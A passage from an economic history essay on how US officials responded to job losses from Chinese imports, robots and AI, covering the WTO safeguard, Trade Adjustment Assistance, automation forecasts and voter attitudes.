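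Officials could reply to such warnings that Chinese goods were mostly replacing goods from elsewhere in Asia, as argued in a text distributed that March by USINFO (2000), a US government information service. Between 1989 and 1999, China's share of American footwear imports had risen from 9% to 60%, while the combined share of Hong Kong, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had fallen from 51% to 2%. An American shoe worker who lost a job to Taiwanese imports in 1985 could not lose the same job to Chinese imports in 1999. The argument was accurate about the 1990s, but it was weak evidence about how Chinese imports would affect furniture and other goods that American factories still made in large quantities.

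The House approved permanent status by 237 votes to 197 in May 2000, and China joined the WTO in December 2001. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott later found that American factory jobs fell fastest in the industries where the threatened tariff increase had been largest. The official forecast could hardly have captured this, because it modelled changes in tariffs, and the important change was in how safe firms felt about moving production to China.

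### The China safeguard

Congress did not rely entirely on the forecasts. China had agreed that for 12 years after it joined the WTO, other members could restrict a surge in imports of a particular Chinese product, and Congress wrote a procedure for this into the 2000 law. A firm or union could petition the International Trade Commission, which would recommend a tariff or quota if it found that rapidly rising imports were a significant cause of injury to an American industry. This test was much easier to meet than the 1962 test for workers, because a significant cause did not have to be the largest one. But the president could refuse relief if he thought it would cost the economy more than it was worth or damage national security.

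The commissioners found injury in four of the six cases they decided during George W. Bush's presidency, and Bush refused relief in all four. The cases concerned parts for mobility scooters, wire coat hangers, iron fittings for water pipes, and steel pipe. Bush argued that buyers would switch to other foreign suppliers, and that the cost to American customers, such as dry cleaners, would exceed the benefit to producers. Manufacturers had little reason to spend money on further petitions, and the next case came only after he left office.

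In September 2009 President Obama accepted a petition from the steelworkers' union and put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres, falling to 25% in the third year. Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry of the Peterson Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated that the tariff saved at most 1,200 jobs and cost American tyre buyers $1.1 billion in 2011, or about $900,000 per job. Much of the trade moved to other Asian countries, as Bush had predicted in the earlier cases. China retaliated with duties on American chicken.

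Each of Bush's refusals was therefore defensible on its own. But the safeguard was supposed to reduce the risk that the vote of 2000 posed to workers, and it protected nobody during the years when imports grew fastest. Hanson (2026), in *Righting Globalization's Wrongs*, still thinks safeguard tariffs could have spread the surge over a longer period. Officials would have had to apply them early and to many products at once, because a tariff on one kind of pipe could not have done that.

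### What the imports did

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and compared how they changed between 1990 and 2007. They assigned each zone a share of the growth in Chinese imports based on the industries it had at the start. Suppose Chinese furniture imports rise by $10 billion and American furniture makers employ 500,000 people. A zone with 5,000 of those workers has 1% of the industry, so its share is $100 million. If the zone has 100,000 workers across all industries, its exposure is $1,000 per worker.

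Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture of every kind, which helps domestic factories too and hides the harm from imports. To avoid this problem, the three economists used the growth in China's sales of the same products to eight other rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia. Growth common to all these markets probably came from changes inside China. They also found that the exposed zones had not already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

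For each $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade, factory employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points of the working-age population, and total employment by almost 0.8. If the imaginary furniture zone has 140,000 people of working age, that is roughly 830 factory jobs and 1,080 jobs in total. About three-quarters of those without work had stopped looking, so the unemployment rate did not reflect most of the damage. Employment fell by 1.1 points among people who had never been to college and by 0.4 among those who had. Average weekly earnings fell by about 0.8%, almost entirely outside manufacturing, perhaps because laid-off factory workers competed for jobs in shops and on building sites while their neighbours had less to spend. There was no clear sign that people moved away.

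These places did receive extra public money, but mostly through programmes unrelated to trade. The table gives the estimated rise in yearly payments per resident for each $1,000 of exposure per worker.

| Payment | Increase per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| Retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Federal income assistance, including food stamps | $7.20 |
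| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |

Total public payments rose by about $58, so Trade Adjustment Assistance provided 0.4% of the increase. Some of these figures are imprecise, including the one for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but the difference between 23 cents and $8.40 is too large to be measurement error. Autor and colleagues calculate that about one in ten of the people who lost work ended up on disability insurance. Most people who go onto it stay until they retire or die, so a programme for people too ill to work was serving as very expensive unemployment insurance. Even with this help, the towns were much poorer, because wage income fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult.

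Applicants for disability insurance must pass a strict medical test, but they do not have to show why the factory closed. Trade Adjustment Assistance required a petition for the whole group of workers, approval from the Labor Department and, usually, enrolment in training. Until 2009 it was also largely limited to people who made goods, so a waitress whose customers had all worked at the furniture factory could not claim.

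### How many jobs

Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition had eliminated 1.53 million American factory jobs by 2007, about a fifth of the decline since 1990. They were cautious, counting only the roughly half of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States that came from changes in China. Counting all of that growth would have raised the share to 44%. In 2016 Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, estimated that Chinese competition had eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

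Other economists doubt that the national loss was so large. The method measures how much worse exposed places did than unexposed ones. If employment falls by 3% in one town and rises by 2% in another, imports may have reduced employment by 5% in the first town and had no effect on the second. Or they may have reduced it by 3% in the first and raised it by 2% in the second, where firms could now buy cheaper parts. Comparing the two towns cannot show which explanation is right. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that American exports to the world created nearly as many jobs between 1991 and 2007 as Chinese imports destroyed. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro built a model of the whole economy in which trade with China eliminated about 550,000 factory jobs, other industries hired more people, and Americans were slightly better off on average.

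These objections are serious and make the total of 2 million uncertain. But the critics mostly agree that factory towns lost jobs and that the new jobs appeared elsewhere.

In 2021 Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that places exposed to Chinese competition were still suffering in 2019, although that competition had levelled off around 2010. A 2025 study by the same three with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, which used records that follow individual workers, found that by 2019 these places had gained more jobs than they had lost. However, the new jobs were mainly in lower-paid services such as health care, shops and restaurants, and most had gone to young people and immigrants. Few former factory workers had moved into them or left town. This resembles what happened to telephone operators after their exchanges converted to dialling. An official who looked only at the number of jobs in these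 towns in 2019 would have thought the towns had recovered.

### Why economists took so long to notice

The losses barely showed in national figures. Autor and colleagues attribute 982,000 lost factory jobs to China between 2000 and 2007, or about 140,000 a year in an economy with about 135 million jobs. American employers were hiring around 5 million people a month. Unemployment was 4.0% in 2000 and 4.6% in 2007.

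In the 1990s many economists were also studying a different question, whether trade was making American incomes more unequal. Krugman (2019), in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, explains that he and others compared broad classes of workers, such as people with and without a college education. Manufactured imports from developing countries were then only about 2% of rich countries' output, too little to change the wages of a whole class by much. He thinks this conclusion was probably correct at the time. But they paid little attention to workers in particular industries and towns, which he calls "a major mistake". Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, a reply to an earlier version of his argument, objects that he still concedes too much, because trade did not hold down the wages of less skilled Americans at all before the mid-1990s. That objection is also about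 a whole class of workers, so even if it is right, it doesn't show how trade affected a furniture town.

Hanson, who co-wrote the 2013 study with two others, adds that economists expected people to move. In standard models, workers leave a town where wages have fallen until wages even out across the country. But factory workers were often over 40, had no degree and owned a house that nobody wanted to buy. Economists had known since the early 1990s that people who lose a long-held job often never regain their old pay. They had not worked out what happens when thousands of people in one town lose such jobs at once, and then stop eating out, spend less on housing and pay less in local taxes.

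Krugman offers the partial excuse that nobody in 1995 could have known how fast Chinese exports would grow. The excuse is weaker for officials in 2000, who knew which goods China was good at making and had yearly government figures on employment by industry in every county. Autor and colleagues later built their measure of exposure from the same figures. A few analysts could have listed the most vulnerable counties before the vote, and the government could have watched them. The warnings came from unions and textile firms with an obvious interest in the outcome, which was a good reason to check their numbers but not to skip the county analysis. Officials relied on a national forecast and discounted the warnings, much as Eisenhower's administration had discounted the one about depressed towns.

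### What finally changed policy

Voters had been reacting to job losses from trade for some time. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, matched applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance between 1996 and 2004 with votes in some 3,000 counties. The president's party lost considerably more support when local jobs went to foreign competition than when they went for other reasons, and it lost the most when jobs were offshored. Between 2000 and 2004, the loss of support was smaller in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. The approvals were not random, and counties with energetic unions or state officials may have differed in other ways. But if Margalit is right, compensation reduces some of the political backlash, as Kennedy had hoped.

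Later research mostly points the same way. *Winners and Losers in International Trade* links rising imports to a lower national vote for the president's party, and rising exports to a higher one. In *Gone For Good*, Baccini and Weymouth (2019) studied the elections from 2008 to 2016 and found that voters punished the president's party more when the laid-off factory workers were white. They suggest that white voters saw the loss of factory work as a threat to their social status as well as their income. Blame also matters here, because politicians can blame a foreign country for imports more easily than they can blame anyone for a machine. Researchers later tested this difference in experiments.

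Donald Trump campaigned against China and against trade agreements in 2016, and won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi estimated that he would have lost all three if Chinese competition had grown half as much since 2000. In an election that close, many other things could also have changed the result. Still, the election put the China shock on the agenda of both parties, which the research of 2013 had not done.

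Trump responded with new tariffs, which covered more than 12% of American imports by September 2018, according to Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024). China and other countries retaliated against American exports, and farmers suffered most. That summer, a few months before the midterm elections, the administration announced $12 billion in aid for them, about 16 times that year's budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Officials required little evidence of harm from a well-organised group so close to an election. Farmers did not have to prove that foreign tariffs were the major cause of their losses, or even that they had lost anything. The government paid most of them a fixed amount for each bushel or animal they produced.

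The tariffs did little for jobs in the factory towns. In *Help for the Heartland* (2024), Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson again compared commuting zones, this time by exposure to American tariffs, foreign retaliation and farm subsidies. Protected industries did not gain jobs, retaliation led to job losses, and the subsidies made up for only part of those losses. Yet the places that the tariffs protected became more Republican by 2020. Voters there may have valued having someone on their side, or expected the jobs to come later. Joe Biden kept most of the tariffs, and Trump raised them much further in 2025.

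Krugman opposed the tariffs in 2019, although he admitted that economists had been wrong about the harm from trade. He argued that the rapid growth in trade was over and that firms and workers had adapted to it, so reversing it would cause new disruption. Hanson agrees that tariffs are the wrong tool and would not prevent job losses from technology. Although he acknowledges that the help now comes about twenty years late, he would rather subsidise training and investment in distressed places, provided that officials monitor the results and don't simply compete to attract large firms.

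### The end of Trade Adjustment Assistance

While both parties were promising to protect factory workers, Congress let their compensation programme lapse. It wound down in two stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2021) set out in advance. From July 2021, service workers no longer qualified, and neither did many people whose factory had moved to a country without an American free trade agreement. A move to Mexico could still qualify a plant's workers for help, but a move to China alone could not. On 1 July 2022 the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers.

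Nobody had shown that the programme was no longer needed. Congress had usually renewed it together with the president's authority to negotiate trade agreements, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Regulations Removed*, a note from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That authority also expired in the summer of 2021, and no president has pressed hard to get it back. With no trade agreement to get through Congress, presidents didn't need the votes that the programme had been designed to win.

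The remaining work in 2026 is mostly administration. Workers approved before the cut-off keep a lifetime right to training, so the states have to maintain staff and systems for them, even in years when nobody takes part. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists a budget of $50.3 million for 2026 and a request for $28.8 million for 2027. Congress provided about $790 million in 2017.

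People have kept applying. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) lists 1,147 petitions, covering an estimated 192,296 workers, that the department held in March 2025 and could not legally investigate. The department would have turned many of them down, since the employers include restaurants, parcel carriers and department stores. But others, such as those involving a shoe company in Arkansas and yarn mills in Georgia, look much like the old cases.

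Senators proposed the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025*, which would reopen the programme under its June 2021 rules. A longer bill, introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026, would let a single worker file a petition and repeal the clause that narrowed eligibility. By then, others were suggesting a similar programme for workers displaced by AI. If Congress copied the old test, those workers would have to prove that AI caused their job loss, which is even more disputed than whether trade did.

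## Robots and computerisation, 2013–2022

While voters and politicians argued about China, researchers were again warning that machines would take over much of people's work. US unemployment was still above 7% in September 2013, when Frey and Osborne first circulated their estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The figure made headlines around the world and appeared in White House reports, but by 2022 Congress had passed no major law to help workers replaced by machines. Officials had a wide range of forecasts to choose from, and the workers most at risk were not asking for such a law.

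### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used a Labor Department database that describes the work done in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each one 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They also took nine scores from the database for abilities or conditions that were difficult for computers to handle, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and cramped workspaces. An algorithm trained on the scores and labels for the 70 occupations then estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 0.7 employed 47% of American workers.

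Frey and Osborne tested the algorithm a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the pair correctly about nine times in ten. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as safe, but the algorithm gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne wanted the algorithm to overrule mistaken labels, but in this case the original label looks more accurate, since American restaurants still employed about 2 million servers in 2022.

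The 47% was not a forecast of job losses either. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They did not consider whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker, whether the law would allow automation, or what new jobs might appear, and they gave the period only as "perhaps a decade or two". If a machine can do a cashier's work but costs twice as much, the shop will keep the cashier, but the job still counts towards the 47%. Many people who quoted the figure left out these caveats.

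### A reply of 9%

In the best-known reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) objected that people with the same job title do different work. Suppose 80 of 100 bookkeepers also advise clients and sort out disputes, while the other 20 only enter figures. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high-risk or none of them, while a method that looks at each person's tasks might count 20. Using a survey of individual workers, Arntz and her colleagues found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 rich countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The American figure was also 9%. Two other OECD researchers arrived at 14% in 2018.

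The task-based method describes people's work more realistically, but it can miss a good deal of displacement. If software does half the work of each of 100 bookkeepers, the method may count none of their jobs as automatable, yet the employer may need only 50 of them. Even 9% of the roughly 138 million jobs in Frey and Osborne's data is more than 12 million, or five times the highest estimate of American job losses to Chinese imports. The comparison is loose, because the 12 million are jobs that machines could do, while the China figure counts jobs already lost.

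Officials could therefore cite 47% to support a request for a training budget, or 9% to justify doing nothing. Neither figure came with a date, which a government would need to decide when to start preparing.

### The White House and the Treasury

President Obama's staff published two reports on AI in late 2016. The first, in October, was mainly about research, safety and regulation. The second, in December, was about the economy. In it, his advisers cited estimates that 9% to 47% of jobs were threatened over the next decade or so. They added that about 6% of American jobs disappear every three months anyway, as firms shrink or close, and that slightly more appear. These figures show how much turnover the economy can absorb. But a waiter whose café closes can usually do the same job at a new one, while a bookkeeper is much less likely to find similar work when every firm is buying the same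 software.

Obama's advisers recommended action despite the uncertainty. They thought self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. They calculated from Frey and Osborne's scores that 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. They wanted more AI research, but also better unemployment insurance, wage insurance for people who had to take a worse-paid job, and about six times as much spending on job training. Like the 1966 automation commission, they were fairly calm about the total number of jobs but still recommended compensation. But Obama had a month left in office, and Congress had already ignored several of these proposals.

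On 24 March 2017, Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury secretary, told Mike Allen of Axios in an interview that the threat from AI was 50 to 100 years away. Allen had just suggested seven years, according to Gizmodo Australia's transcript of the video. Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) also quotes Mnuchin as "not worried at all" about robots displacing people in the near future. AIER, the website of a free-market research institute, defended him on the grounds that Allen had asked only about AI and that Mnuchin had spoken elsewhere in the interview about automation replacing low-paid jobs.

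The remark was badly timed. Fortune (2017) set it beside two new studies. One, published by the accounting firm PwC on the same day as the remark, put 38% of American jobs at high risk by 2030. In the other, published the following week, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each industrial robot installed between 1990 and 2007 had eliminated 6.2 jobs in the surrounding area. They put the national loss at 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. That is small for an economy of America's size, but these losses had already happened, many of them in the car-making districts of the Midwest.

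In June Mnuchin told a House hearing that he had been thinking of robots like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. He accepted that robots had already arrived and that workers needed to prepare for them. But his change of mind evidently did not extend to spending. The administration's budget that spring would have cut the Labor Department's funding by about a fifth, with some of the largest cuts falling on job training. Congress rejected most of the cuts.

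A panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, asked for better data in April 2017. Its chairmen, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, wrote in *Nature* that policymakers were "flying blind". They wanted statisticians to combine official surveys with records from private firms such as job sites. The Census Bureau soon began asking companies whether they used robots or AI, and later whether this had changed how many people they employed. The answers showed no clear overall effect. Like the case studies of the 1950s, they left out the people firms never hired.

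### A robot tax in Brussels and a ministry in Berlin

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted on a resolution about robots, drafted by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist. Her draft covered matters such as who should pay when a robot injures someone. It also suggested that countries should consider a general basic income, and that companies might have to report how much robots contributed to their results so that governments could tax them if employment fell. The centre-right and liberal groups removed these two suggestions, and the rest passed by 396 votes to 123. Delvaux complained that these groups had refused to consider the possible harm to jobs. Opponents of the tax had a reasonable case, since it was hard to say whether a ticket machine or a spreadsheet was a robot, and a tax might send investment abroad. But they could have deleted the tax and kept some help for workers.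 Members did ask the European Commission to monitor job trends.

Germany's labour ministry started earlier and went further. In April 2015 it opened a public consultation called Work 4.0 with unions, employers and researchers. It also paid for a study that applied both methods to Germany. The researchers, two of whom later wrote the OECD paper, got 42% by occupation and 12% by task. In another forecast for the ministry, faster digitalisation would eliminate about 750,000 jobs in 27 industries by 2030 and create about a million in 13 others.

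The German ministry planned for the 750,000 expected job losses despite the expected net gain of 250,000 jobs. In November 2016 it proposed widening unemployment insurance so that it would also pay to retrain people who still had jobs. A law that took effect in January 2019 did much of this by letting the Federal Employment Agency pay part of the course fees and wages of employees whose work technology might replace, with the largest share for the smallest firms. Workers did not have to prove that a machine was about to take their job; a similar requirement had wrecked the early American trade programme. Few firms used the scheme in its first years, partly because the paperwork was heavy and many employers had never heard of it.

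Germany's labour ministry ran the inquiry, and unions had a recognised place in it. The country was under no more pressure to act than America, since its unemployment was lower for most of this period.

### Whom workers blamed

*Attitudes, interests, and the politics of trade* (Frieden, 2022) notes that in 2016, major candidates in both American parties campaigned openly against trade for the first time in at least 75 years. *Misattributed Blame* (Wu, 2018) reports that Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate who acknowledged the challenge of automation, and that her campaign website mentioned it only six times. When a national election survey asked voters for the country's most important problem, only three of about 3,650 answers concerned automation or technology.

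Wu matched the occupations of people in that survey with Frey and Osborne's scores. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she allowed for education, income and party. The same was true of people in jobs such as teaching and waiting tables, which imports hardly affect. She concludes that they were blaming foreigners for insecurity caused by machines. This is plausible, but the survey was taken at a single point in time, so some other difference between these workers could explain the result.

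In mid-2018, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, showed 5,685 Americans a short news story about a garment plant with 900 workers. A comparison group read only about the plant's plans for the year. Everyone else read that the plant was about to close, for one of several randomly assigned reasons. The consequences for the workers were the same in each version. Respondents then chose whether the government should do nothing, give the workers financial help, or restrict clothing imports.

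| Cause given in the story | Chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |

The percentages allow for differences in people's backgrounds and politics. The stories about France and Cambodia were identical except for the country's name. Among Trump's firm supporters, 17% wanted restrictions when there was no closure, 25% when technology was the cause and 56% when the work went to Cambodia. Among Clinton's firm supporters, the figures were 7%, 8% and 16%.

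Most people who read about new technology wanted financial help for the workers, but so did about 70% of the comparison group, so reading the story made little difference. Only the story about bad management clearly raised support for financial help. The design may understate how much people wanted to help, because those who favoured both tariffs and benefits had to choose one. People also could not choose to restrict the machines.

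People's beliefs about why jobs disappeared affect their policy views as well as their feelings. Two further experiments in Mutz's *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021) found that people who attributed lost factory jobs to trade rather than automation became less favourable to trade and more confident that tariffs could bring the jobs back. Telling people the facts does not seem to reverse this effect. In three studies, Baobao Zhang gave Americans evidence that automation threatened more jobs than trade or immigration did, but their views on trade and immigration stayed the same, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

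Two later experiments appear to conflict. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, reports that reading about technological displacement increased Republicans' support for immigration limits and Democrats' support for tariffs. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, asked 2,977 Americans about a food company that was laying off a fifth of its staff, and found that naming robots as the cause if anything reduced support for such measures. The results probably differ because Ladreit's comparison group also read about layoffs, without being told the cause, while Wu's did not read about job losses. News of job losses may turn people against foreigners whatever the cause, especially if they have to guess the cause.

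Ladreit also asked why robots provoked so little anger. Most of her respondents thought the company was justified in automating, and the story made them more anxious about American jobs but not about their own. Nearly three-quarters of those given no reason for the layoffs supported retraining and financial help for the workers, and telling respondents that robots were the cause did not change this. Most people would have agreed with a politician who proposed compensation, but probably without much enthusiasm.

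### Slowing the machines down

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that most workers in Spain thought new technology was good for their workplace, but a worried minority wanted the government to slow it down. The worried workers did not favour compensation any more than other workers did. This is a problem for economists' usual advice, which is to allow the technology and compensate the people who lose out. People who like their jobs may not consider benefit payments a fair exchange for them.

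American polls could overstate support for restrictions on technology. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, cite a Pew survey in which 85% of Americans favoured limiting machines to hazardous jobs, but Pew had asked people to imagine a future in which machines could do most human work. Participants in Wu's experiment were reluctant to support restrictions on technology.

Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that people became more supportive of regulating a technology when it was described as foreign-made. A machine affects workers in the same way wherever it is made, so this is good evidence that having foreigners to blame makes the difference.

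### Why politicians gained little

Robots usually belong to the voter's own employer, who can say that the firm would have closed without them. The people who lose from robots are also scattered. *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022) reviews research suggesting that workers in routine jobs have lost most from recent technology and lean towards populist parties, while a large group of winners supports the status quo. Frey, Berger and Chen estimated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robots had not spread before 2016. Others make the same claim about Chinese imports, and both could be right because the election was so close. But Trump won these voters by talking about trade and immigration.

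Some of the people most exposed to robots stopped voting. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) compared counties in federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Turnout fell where robots spread but not where imports rose, although both had reduced incomes by similar amounts. In their survey experiment, people thought the government could do much less about automation than about trade. Politicians have little to lose by ignoring automation if voters don't expect them to act on it.

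Politicians who did raise jobs gained little from it. Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko found that candidates who made jobs a priority did not reliably gain support, even from voters whose own work was at risk, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*. Andrew Yang, a businessman, sought the Democratic nomination for 2020 almost entirely on automation and promised every adult $1,000 a month. He left the race after winning about 3% of the vote in New Hampshire. His defeat is weak evidence because he was a newcomer with no party base, but it is unlikely to have encouraged other candidates to copy him.

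Organised workers did better by bargaining with their employers than by appealing to governments. In 2018 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won a contract that ruled out fully automated terminals. They had leverage because, like the railroad firemen of 1963, they could stop freight from moving.

### Was there anything to respond to?

A simpler explanation for the lack of action is that the jobs did not disappear. American unemployment fell to 3.5% by the end of 2019, and employers had added more than 15 million jobs since Frey and Osborne's paper. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should have grown much faster than it did. It rose by little more than 1% a year in the 2010s, far more slowly than in the 1960s, when a presidential commission had found no technological revolution under way. Unemployment jumped to nearly 15% in April 2020, but Covid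 was the obvious cause. Two years later there were almost two vacancies for each unemployed person.

Officials who doubted that mass unemployment was coming were right about those years. Low unemployment explains why nobody declared an emergency, but not why the government treated trade differently. Trump imposed his first large tariffs in 2018, when unemployment was about 4%, to help places that had lost factory jobs years before. Robots had also eliminated jobs in some of those places, but voters had somebody to blame for the jobs lost to trade.

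Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, but the order in which they expected jobs to be automated already looks wrong. They expected machines to replace most transport, office and factory workers first. They gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% chance of automation, but the number of these drivers rose from about 1.5 million in 2010 to nearly 2 million in 2022. They expected creative work to be automated much later, and noted that no chatbot could yet pass for a person. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write essays and computer code, and by 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems while most trucks still had drivers. A government that had acted on the forecast in 2013 by retraining truck drivers as programmers would have moved them from a growing occupation to one that AI affected sooner.

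## AI and jobs, 2025–2026: what officials say and what the data can show

In 2025 and 2026, American officials repeatedly told the public AI was not taking people's jobs. National statistics mostly supported them, since unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But payroll records suggested employers were hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI could do most of the work. Officials also tended to cite current figures when asked about the future or about whether to help people.

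### What officials said

Officials were responding to drastic warnings. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised President Trump on AI, called such predictions "as overhyped as AGI itself" in a post on X that August. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. As Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Sacks argued that AI models still needed people to give them context, write detailed prompts and check the results. That was a fair description of the models of 2025, but one person supervising a good model may still do the work of three.

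Jacob Helberg, another White House adviser, spoke at a conference in September 2025. According to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers*, he accepted that AI might displace people but expected other opportunities to appear, as they had with computers. He thought the idea that the government must "hold the hands of every single person getting displaced" underestimated people's resourcefulness.

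The Council of Economic Advisers made the fullest official argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which the White House published in January 2026. The council described the evidence on employment so far as mixed. For the longer term it relied partly on Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased total demand for coal. By the same logic, AI would increase employment if it made workers much more productive, firms passed the savings on to customers, and customers then bought enough extra to make up for the labour saved on each item.

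This last condition can be hard to meet. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract, of which $600 pays for lawyers' time and $400 for everything else. AI halves the lawyers' time, and the firm cuts its price to $700. To keep all its lawyers busy, that 30% price cut has to double the number of contracts it sells. The council's economists did have a good example in radiologists, whose employment was at a historic high although people had once expected AI to replace them.

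They also named two ways AI could break the historical pattern: it could learn to work as independently as people do, or it could greatly raise productivity without creating new demand for labour. They wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, still could not complete substantial projects, but that the length of task an agent could finish was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have roughly tripled between January and December 2026, so the agents' limits were becoming a weaker reason for reassurance.

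In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research alarmed stock market investors with a scenario in which AI made much human labour obsolete and consumer spending fell. Pierre Yared, the council's acting chairman, told Bloomberg that the scenario violated "some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He said that AI would either raise production, income and spending or fail to deliver on its promise.

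Yared was right that extra production creates extra income for somebody, but the accounting does not show who gets it. Suppose a call centre earns $10 million a year, pays 100 people a total of $6 million, and then replaces half of them with AI. Wages fall by $3 million, while its profits and its payments to the AI supplier together rise by $3 million. Total income is the same, but 50 people are out of work. Whether anybody hires them depends on what the recipients do with the $3 million, which was Leontief's point about the horses.

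Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, made the strongest claim about the present when he told CNBC in May 2026 that there was "no sign in the data" that anybody was losing their job to AI. According to TechRadar's *There's no sign in the data that AI is costing anybody*, he added that a large task force was studying the future, and that firms that adopted AI tended to increase their revenue and even their employment. Growth at these firms is weak evidence that AI isn't eliminating jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, and they may be taking business from rivals that then cut jobs.

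Hassett was just as calm on 4 December, when the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. *Trump Goon Throws Him Under the Bus Over Bad Jobs Figures*, a hostile Daily Beast article (Von Lehe, 2026), quotes him as saying that this was "what full employment looks like". He argued that immigration restrictions had slowed population growth so much that the country might need only about 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. Employers added an average of 47,000 a month from September to November, which fits his argument. He also said that three more months like November in a row would change his mind. Officials seldom say what would change theirs.

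In January 2026 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, accepted that some jobs would be lost because of AI, though she expected it to create others.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that fears about AI and jobs are overblown may mean that AI has had no effect so far, that it will have no large effect, or that the government need not act. Hassett's remark in May was about the present, so it can be checked against employment figures. Sacks and Yared made predictions, and what will happen by 2030 can't be settled with figures from 2026. Helberg expected some displacement but argued that people would cope without government action.

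Officials can be right about current job losses and still be wrong about whether to prepare for future ones. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is a little too strong, because waiting is sometimes the better choice, but low unemployment is not a reason to wait.

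### The workforce as a whole

The national figures are the officials' best evidence. Unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025 and fell over the following year, while AI models improved quickly and more firms used them. Amodei's prediction extends to 2030, but the national rate showed no sign of it yet.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, compares the share of workers in each occupation with the share when ChatGPT appeared. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the occupations in which it can do the most work should be shrinking as a share of the total. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published in October 2025, described the lab's first results. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly moved in 33 months, and exposed occupations did not account for a growing share of the unemployed. The mix of occupations was changing slightly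 faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT appeared.

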